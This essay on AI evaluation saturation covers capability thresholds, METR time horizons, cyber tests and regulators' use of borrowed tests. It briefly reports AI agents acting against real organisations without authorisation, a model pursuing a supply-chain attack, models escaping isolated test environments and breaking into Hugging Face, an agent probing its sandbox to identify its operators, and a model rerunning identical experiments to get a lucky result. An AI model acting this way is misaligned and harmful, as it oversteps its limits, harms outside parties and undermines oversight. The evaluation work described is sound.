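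### What was left for Mythos Preview

By April, Anthropic said, its newest model had saturated many of its "most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Anthropic was left with performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and reports from internal users, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable.

Some tests were not yet saturated, so each of Mythos Preview's failures on them could still support a modest claim about what it couldn't do. Outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to rediscover. It found four, although time limits held it back, and the older Opus 4.6 found two. In a biological design task from Dyno Therapeutics, Mythos Preview beat three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test but not the best of them. It also failed to complete a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of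 a properly configured sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run a model.

Anthropic had by then rewritten its policy on AI research. The question was now whether a model could replace the company's whole research staff, or whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic adapted an index from Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. It intended this comparison to rule out a speedup caused by AI, reasoning that if progress had not accelerated at all, AI could not be accelerating it.

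The measure did not rule anything out on its first use. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods. Saturation also affected the index, because most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which gave the model's score a wide margin of error.

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The researchers behind the gains attributed them to human work, though Anthropic could not publish the details and shared more only with outside reviewers. The acceleration reflected help from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect was still to come. Staff reported being about four times as productive with the model, but computing power also limits research, and Anthropic estimated that the overall pace had less than doubled. Finally, when Anthropic looked into several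 early claims that the model had made a major research contribution, the contributions proved smaller than claimed.

These are reasonable arguments, and the third can be checked in principle. But the second also means the index cannot show what the model will do next, which is what a regulator most wants to know.

Anthropic's main reason was that its staff had used the model heavily every day, and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, but it published examples of failures. In one session, the model ran some 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of being able to within three months.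 Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would lower those numbers, as one had in February, but it did not hold one this time.

### Comparison with a stronger model

Later system cards also argued by comparison that if the most capable model is below a threshold and a new one is no more capable, the new one is below it too. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its conclusion on AI research for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had rested on such a comparison. It used a similar one in July, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

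The reasoning is sound, but it depends entirely on the judgement about the strongest model. In *Claude Opus 5: The System Card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the comparison but complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

The strongest model in June was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic also released to the public as Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic judged that it did not cross the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

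In April, the threshold for novel weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced, expert-backed team to make them. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise the text. By June, the threshold required a model to substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success, which sounds a lot like the help described in the April wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for both novel weapons and AI research.

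The new definition may well be better, since a threshold that every model crosses is of little use. But when the tests have saturated and the definition is also changing, an outsider can't easily tell whether "not crossed" reflects the model's capabilities or the new wording.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again places the model below both thresholds. Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, although no test result had marked the crossing. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can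 be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

### Treating the threshold as crossed

A good argument for keeping existing tests is that a saturated test can still work as a trigger. Once a model passes, the regulator assumes it has crossed the threshold and requires the stronger safeguards, without first settling whether it is really dangerous. If the assumption is wrong, some users are inconvenienced, but failing to restrict a dangerous model could be catastrophic. A regulator that only runs borrowed tests could follow this rule, since it doesn't require writing new ones.

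OpenAI has acted this way at least twice. It treated ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can operate a computer, as "High" for biological risk in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards at the "High" level. In both cases, OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

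Anthropic's cyber tests had also saturated by the time it assessed Opus 4.6 in the same month, but it had no formal cyber threshold to trigger. On AI research it took a partial precaution, judging that the model had not crossed the threshold but still preparing the report on sabotage risks that crossing would have required. By June it was fully applying the precautionary rule to the lower biological threshold, which concerns help with known weapons. It said it was difficult to be sure whether Mythos 5 had crossed that threshold, so it treated the model as if it had.

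The rule worked in these cases because the safeguards for that level already existed. A developer could switch on classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and still sell the model.

The precaution does inconvenience some users. Fable 5's classifiers respond to whole topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Anthropic's own apps send blocked requests to a weaker model. Anthropic said it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. In September it chose a temporarily wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it tried to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers stopped. It had acknowledged in February that blocking could hamper legitimate security research and some defensive work. Such blocks remained in the public versions of Claude Fable 5.1 in September and, according to Exame's *Do fim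 do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), Fable 5.2 in November.

The bigger difficulty is that the trigger works only once for each level. When every new frontier model sets it off, a model just over the threshold gets the same label and safeguards as one far beyond it. How strong those safeguards need to be depends on how capable the model is, which the regulator can't learn from a saturated test.

The regulator also cannot simply apply the rule again at the next level. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had largely saturated its automated tests for the higher biological threshold. A strict precautionary rule would then have required the next level of safeguards. Anthropic kept the lower level of safeguards and relied on trials and expert opinion instead.

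Some of the protections that the higher level calls for were not ready. In June Anthropic said that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic was still developing its defences against this. At this level, acting on a saturated test could therefore mean withholding a model or not training it. Few developers will accept that because of a test that harmless models also pass, and a regulator that insisted on it would have trouble defending the decision.

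Developers can slow down without any test result. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safeguards. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He also proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, and said regulators should be able to block the release or even the training of a model whose risks they find unacceptable. A regulator with that power would have to explain why it blocked one model and allowed another, and it could not do so using a test that both had passed.

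## New abilities that older tests were not built to measure

A regulator can replace every saturated test with a harder one of the same kind and still miss a danger. Suppose a model learns to search databases, run an analysis and correct its own mistakes. Its score on harder chemistry questions may barely change, because they don't measure those abilities, even if the best score on them is still far below the maximum.

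Since 2023, models have learned to reason at length before answering, to use tools and to work through long tasks without help, and users can now set many copies of a model to work on one job. Each change undermined an established way of testing. Evaluators have adapted fairly well to most of these changes, but they still lack a standard way to measure what a group of AI agents can do.

### Reasoning at length

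Until late 2024, most models answered questions almost immediately, so a tester could put the same questions to every model and give each a single score. In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model". These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers measure that writing in tokens (short fragments of words), and the tester has to decide how many tokens to pay for.

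A single score does not show how large a token budget the evaluator chose. After experiments with the security company Irregular, AISI reported in 2026 that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. It later found that raising the computing limit changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. The newest models gain most from extra tokens, so a regulator who tests every generation on the same small budget will probably underestimate progress.

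Evaluators have responded by reporting a curve instead of a single score. For the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of steps each model completes against the number of tokens it has used. A regulator can use the curve to see what a model achieves with a criminal group's budget or a state's. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably still improve beyond that. When the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the testers have found only a lower limit on the model's ability.

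### Using tools

When testers connect a model to a search engine or a command line, it can do some of the work that it could otherwise only describe. A test made of written questions can't measure how well it does that work.

AISI saw this in biology. Its agents could find and download DNA sequences from online databases, even when the instructions didn't say which sequences to use or where to look. They still struggled to join the sequences in the right order to design a complete plasmid, a small ring of DNA that genetic engineers use. A written exam on plasmids would have tested knowledge but not the new skill or its limit.

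Tool use also made the harness part of what a test measures. In AISI's comparison of harnesses on SWE-bench, the newest model in a minimal harness had historically performed worse than the best agent built on the previous generation. A tester who ran each new model in a minimal harness would therefore have underestimated the frontier by a generation. By the end of 2025 the gap was narrowing, but AISI could not tell whether this was because harnesses mattered less or because SWE-bench was saturating.

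Testers now have to work on the harness before they measure anything. METR's staff first try each new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set, so that they don't tune the harness to the tasks used to measure ability. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives an example of such a failure, in which the instructions leave out a file path that the scoring program expects, so the test measures whether the model guesses the path.

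El Filali and Bedar also argue that one success proves little, because an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable. That is the right standard for a company buying a product. But for a regulator looking for dangerous abilities, even one success can matter, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once.

### Long tasks and the time horizon

Tools let models carry out many actions in sequence. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. These percentages depend on which tasks are in the suite, so they can't be compared with scores from a harder successor.

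*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed a scale that doesn't depend on one test suite, called the time horizon. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work and doesn't directly measure how long the model runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

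METR bases its estimate of a task's length on how long the task takes people, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If three people took one, two and four hours, the task would count as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.

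Timing how long tasks take people lets researchers combine very different tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study put 66 tiny programming tasks, which take one to 30 seconds, on the same scale as research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours. No single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025.

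METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the formula gives one half. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

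A model with a 50% horizon of h = 4 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour and succeeds on 16-hour tasks about 20% of the time. Its 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A regulator worried about an attacker who can make many attempts might care more about the 20% horizon, which requires even longer tasks to measure than the 50% horizon.

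The curve averages over tasks that vary a good deal. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to days

Some of the figures in the table are METR's own, and others are rounded versions of them. Lee rounds METR's 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to four, and is also the source for the other figures up to GPT-5 and for Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Claude Mythos Preview figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

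| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in 37 months, or once every four and a half months.

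The words "at least" in the last row mark the limit of what the suite can measure. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated". Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

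Five tasks are too few to measure a model's ability precisely. This calculation assumes each task is a single pass or fail, which is roughly right when a model tends to solve a given task every time or never. A model that can do half of all such tasks would pass at least four of the five about 19% of the time. A model that can do 80% of them would pass three or fewer about 26% of the time. The two models would often get similar results, although the second is far more capable. METR's page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

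METR published a new suite, described by Kinniment and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, or horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, because asking several professionals to spend weeks on one task is slow and expensive. If all human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same, but errors in only the longest tasks would distort the trend.

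### Clean tasks and messy work

Most objections to the time horizon concern the kind of task it uses. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people. METR says that its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and that a person new to a project is the right comparison. It later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

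Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers improve models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction.

Developers' records of real work show the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring but only 25% of coding for the systems that serve models to users. According to Faisal, by contrast, models in METR's tests finish a week's work.

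Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He is probably right about how capable AI is, but there is less doubt that it is improving, because agents in October did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long.

The size of the gap depends on which danger a regulator is concerned about. An attacker breaking into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again, so tasks like METR's may predict hacking ability better than research ability. But real targets may have people defending them, which METR's tasks leave out.

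### The cyber version

AISI applies METR's method to hacking with a "narrow" suite of tasks. In each one, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures horizons at an 80% success rate and limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

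In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows almost threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows nearly sixfold. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

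Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not say whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its test suite could not settle the question. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

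Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the low budget keeps the trend measurable but understates the danger. A regulator can use the capped horizon to see how fast abilities are growing, but not to rule out that a well-funded attacker would get much further.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* offers a partial check by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, so the jump wasn't limited to AISI's tasks. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's simulated networks, which no model had done before.

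### Many agents at once

METR's original paper, which Witkin quotes on this point, listed as a limitation that none of the tasks involved other autonomous agents. METR also doesn't count work as long if people could easily split it up, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This makes sense for measuring the longest single line of work a model can sustain, but it leaves out what many copies could achieve by dividing up a job.

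Running many copies of an agent can make success more likely, even if the copies never communicate. If one agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a system, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, since a model often fails the same task every time, so the gain may be much smaller. Copies that share what they have learned could do better.

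METR runs and scores each copy separately, so it can't measure what copies might gain by working together. No standard test for groups exists yet. A fair one would compare a group with a single agent that has the same total budget, so that testers could separate the benefit of cooperation from the benefit of more computing. It would also have to record how the agents communicate, which makes the harness even more important than it is for one agent.

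### Spotting an ability that no test covers

Evaluators can look for the next gap in their tests by forecasting, studying incidents, and letting capable people and agents explore without a fixed task. All three methods have produced findings in the past year, but they have different weaknesses.

Recent forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range from about 15 to 40 hours between her 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by 5 March she had called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. If a time horizon of a working week on METR's new suite is comparable to these figures, models had reached the top of her range by autumn. AISI's estimate of an eight-month doubling time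 held for three months.

If Naam is right, extrapolations from benchmarks overestimate how well AI does real work, so the errors there ran in the opposite direction. A regulator could use forecasts of scores to decide when to start building a replacement test, but shouldn't treat them as forecasts of harm. Forecasts also extend existing scales, so even a perfect prediction of METR's time horizon would not show what a group of agents could achieve together.

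Incidents reveal abilities that nobody thought to forecast, but only after the fact. In 2026 AISI disclosed that, during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. Its later inquiry examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. By the end of September, AISI had a simulation that measured how often models attempt such attacks. The simulation measures behaviour more than capability, but it shows how quickly a body that writes its own tests can turn an incident into a new test. Learning from incidents in this way works only if someone notices and discloses them.

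Open-ended probing can find an ability earlier. In April AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox on its research platform to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. There was no pass mark for any of these abilities. Anthropic's staff similarly saw Claude Opus 4.6 do things in cybersecurity that its tests didn't capture.

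The weakness of probing is that it produces anecdotes, and the results depend on who is looking and for how long. Someone still has to turn a surprising transcript into a task that others can repeat. AISI has released tools to help, including Transect, which lets evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Evaluators can investigate for longer when they work inside a developer. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its evidence included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October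 and that no outside test had covered.

The result surprised experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. The published report was heavily redacted and omits the analysis of what might slow further progress, so other evaluators can't design tests around everything METR's staff saw.

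## Whether borrowed tests always arrive too late

METR's staff could study unreleased models inside Anthropic, while everyone else had to wait for a redacted report. A regulator that borrows its tests is usually in the second position. The claim that it will therefore always assess yesterday's risks rests on four premises:

1. Capability tests expire quickly.
2. A test that someone else wrote reaches the regulator after a delay.
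3. New dangers appear first where no test exists.
4. Only people who can design tests can respond to a new danger in time.

There is good evidence that tests expire quickly. Several prominent recent tests lasted little more than a year, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

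The rest of the argument is weaker. Borrowing a test takes time, but not necessarily longer than the test stays useful. The premise about new dangers is nearly true by definition, since a danger that a test already covers is hardly new to testers. It supports having in-house designers only if they would notice untested dangers sooner than outsiders would. The argument depends most on the last premise, which has the least evidence behind it.

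### What a delay costs

Suppose a test stays useful for L months after its authors first use it, and reaches the regulator after a transfer delay of D months. The regulator then gets

months of use = L − D, or zero if D is longer than L

The table shows this calculation for two useful lives and two delays, along with the share of time the regulator has a working test if the test authors replace each test only when it expires. All the figures are illustrative. The useful lives are in the range of recent tests, but the delays are assumptions.

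| Useful life | Transfer delay | Months of use | Share of time with a working test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 9 months | 5 | 36% |
| 14 months | 1 month | 13 | 93% |
| 6 months | 9 months | 0 | 0% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 5 | 83% |

A regulator gets the same five months of use from a short-lived test that arrives quickly as from a long-lived one that arrives slowly. Cutting the delay may be easier than writing a test that lasts. Much of the delay probably comes from agreeing legal terms, getting security clearance for a protected copy and rebuilding the harness, most of which a regulator can do before the next test exists.

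Authors can also close the gaps by releasing tests more often. If each test stays useful for 14 months and takes nine months to reach the regulator, releasing one every five months would mean that each new test arrives just as the previous one expires. No release schedule helps if the delay is longer than a test's useful life.

Somebody has to build all these replacements. If each new suite must be ready when the old one expires, the average number under construction is

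build time / useful life

If a test suite takes nine months to build and stays useful for 14, keeping it current occupies one team roughly two-thirds of the time. If suites last only six months, an average of 1.5 must be under construction at once. A regulator that wanted its own tests of cyber, chemistry, biology and autonomy would then have six in progress on average.

In-house design removes the transfer delay, but the tests still take time to build. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four and a half months, so it would double twice during a nine-month build. A team that sets its hardest tasks at the limit of today's best model will finish with tasks a quarter as long as they need to be. To avoid this, it has to aim at tasks four times as long as any current model can manage, and it can't check how well they distinguish between models because no model can do them yet.

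### Why outsiders may write too few tests

Borrowing faster doesn't help if nobody has written the test. Esposito and Zhang argue that private suppliers will write too few tests, because a good test benefits many people who never pay for it. Regulators, customers and rival developers can all rely on the same test without using it up.

In their model, a supplier chooses how much to invest, I, in keeping a test valid. Investment raises the test's validity, B, which is worth V(B) to society, and it costs C(I). The best investment for society maximises

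V(B) − C(I)

The supplier captures only a share α of the value, so it maximises

αV(B) − C(I)

More spending is worthwhile for society until the value of a little more validity equals its cost. The supplier stops sooner because it counts only a share α of that value. Suppose, for illustration, that value grows with the logarithm of spending and cost with the square of spending. The supplier then spends √α times the amount that is best for society, so a supplier that counts a quarter of the value spends half that amount.

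The conclusion that private suppliers underinvest follows almost directly from the assumption that α is below one. The size of the shortfall depends on α, which Esposito and Zhang have not measured and list as an open question. The shortfall probably varies by subject. Security companies have commercial reasons to want tests of hacking skill, and several have written some. According to The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026), the security company Irregular launched a benchmark of realistic attacks in late June, and Wiz and Vals AI were building rival benchmarks. Few buyers besides AI developers and governments are likely to want a test of whether a model helps a novice make a virus, so the shortfall is probably larger there.

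Even in cyber, a harder test can cost more than its supplier could recover. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-task test would cost $1 million to $2 million. State security agencies sometimes already hold unpublished flaws, so a government might be able to build this test more cheaply than a company could.

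The model covers suppliers who need a return, which leaves out non-profits such as METR and Epoch AI. But non-profits still need funding, and its source can affect the test. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid to develop Epoch AI's FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Esposito and Zhang add that developers have more reason to influence a test when more depends on the result. A regulator that gives a borrowed test legal force therefore also gives developers a reason to shape the next version.

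The evidence that good test writers are scarce comes from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. Esposito and Zhang use its pay records for more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these people earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This fits the idea that few people can write hard questions, but micro1 benefits from that idea because it sells their labour, and the records cover training and evaluation work in general, not just test writing. If the scarcity is real, a regulator would have to hire from the same small pool.

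### What the calls for public capacity ask for

Esposito and Zhang want publicly funded evaluation institutes, comparable to NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, to write and maintain tests of frontier models. The institutes would run their own programmes to find and pay expert question writers, and would be legally insulated from the companies whose models they test.

Sarma and colleagues call for lasting investment in evaluation outside the frontier developers, to continuously develop new tests and maintain held-out ones. They add that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. But they count non-profits, including RAND itself, among the organisations that could do the work, and RAND would stand to gain from the funding. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

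Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, also wants standardised, public testing tools. Jake Taylor set up the US testing centre that is now CAISI and runs a company called Axiomatic AI. Public tests would let anyone check a developer's claims, but they are the easiest to train on, so a regulator that relied on them would have to replace them more often.

These proposals make a good case for permanent, independent funding of test design, but none shows that the designers have to work for the regulator. A public institute or well-funded non-profit could write the tests and hand them over the day they are finished.

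### Outside tests that arrived in time

The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult virology questions from the non-profit SecureBio, is a counterexample to the claim that borrowed tests always arrive too late. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) dates the test to 2024 and reports that the best models scored about 52% in mid-2026, compared with about 22% for human experts. A regulator that took nine months to adopt it would still have had months to use it. Anthropic's own automated biology tests had largely saturated by February 2026, so in this case an outside test outlasted the developer's own.

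Although the test still has headroom, it can no longer show that a model knows less virology than a specialist, because the best models score more than twice as high as the experts. A regulator that wanted it for that purpose would have been too late.

Adoption can also be almost immediate. Anyone can run a public test on the day its authors release it, though the main drawback is contamination. For a secret test, a standing agreement with the author could cut the delay to the time it takes to install the software.

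Commissioning avoids the transfer delay because the regulator is the first customer. DualChem took about 20 months, but that included setting up the first project of its kind. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other subjects. He was describing his own company's product, but one slow first contract is weak evidence that later ones will be slow. A regulator can also commission the next test before the current one expires, just as an in-house team would have to start its next test early.

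Buying tests from a specialist has its own risk, because one mistake can affect several customers, who may learn of it only after the supplier does. In summer 2026, models undergoing cyber evaluations reached real organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the supplier Irregular traced its customers' separate disclosures to a single fault in one of its evaluation scenarios. A regulator needs staff who can inspect a borrowed environment, even if they could not have built it.

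### Designers who are late with their own tests

Employing test designers does not prevent tests from arriving late. Anthropic has access to its models before anyone else, yet those models saturated many of its own tests, and AISI's designers were late with Zero Energy.

An evaluator with a new test can still be late because it has too little access to the model. Some outside testers told Axios that they had only days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these limits to testing being voluntary, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies.

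Developers decide who may test their models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). They also largely control what gets tested, who pays and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Evidence about a system goes out of date when the developer updates it without giving outsiders access to reassess it, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as frequent.

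Access also determines who sees a new danger first. The developer runs a model for weeks or months before release, so its staff will usually notice a surprising ability before any regulator does, even one that employs test designers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that outside testing should begin during training, since a badly behaved model could already do harm at that stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. A regulator's test just before release would have come too late for that incident, whoever wrote it.

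### A trial that is slow whoever runs it

Some of the most informative tests measure what people can do with a model, and they take months. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience either to a group of 77 that could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, or to a group of 76 that could use only the internet.

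From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants worked four hours each weekday in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received no guidance on their five tasks, which together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial found no sign of a benefit, but with so few finishers it could have missed a large one. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

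The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed. By a standard calculation, a study needs roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, over three times as many as took part. A repeat large enough to answer the question would need much more laboratory space or time.

Finer measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the team tracked, more people in the model group completed the step. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

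The results came out on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. By then, the longest time horizon on METR's scale had grown to about 12 hours, from about three when GPT-5 was released the previous August. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August, during the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

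A regulator that had run this trial itself would have avoided the wait of about six months for publication. It would still have needed time to recruit people and get ethical approval, followed by eight weeks in the laboratory. An outsider could have saved most of those six months by arranging to see the results early. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI developers), each had a seat on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. A regulator could ask for a seat on the same terms.

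The results are out of date, but the test has not expired. Only about one participant in 17 completed the core tasks, so scores still have nearly all their room to rise, and a regulator could borrow the protocol and repeat it with a current model. Until new results arrive, the regulator can require stronger safeguards as a precaution.

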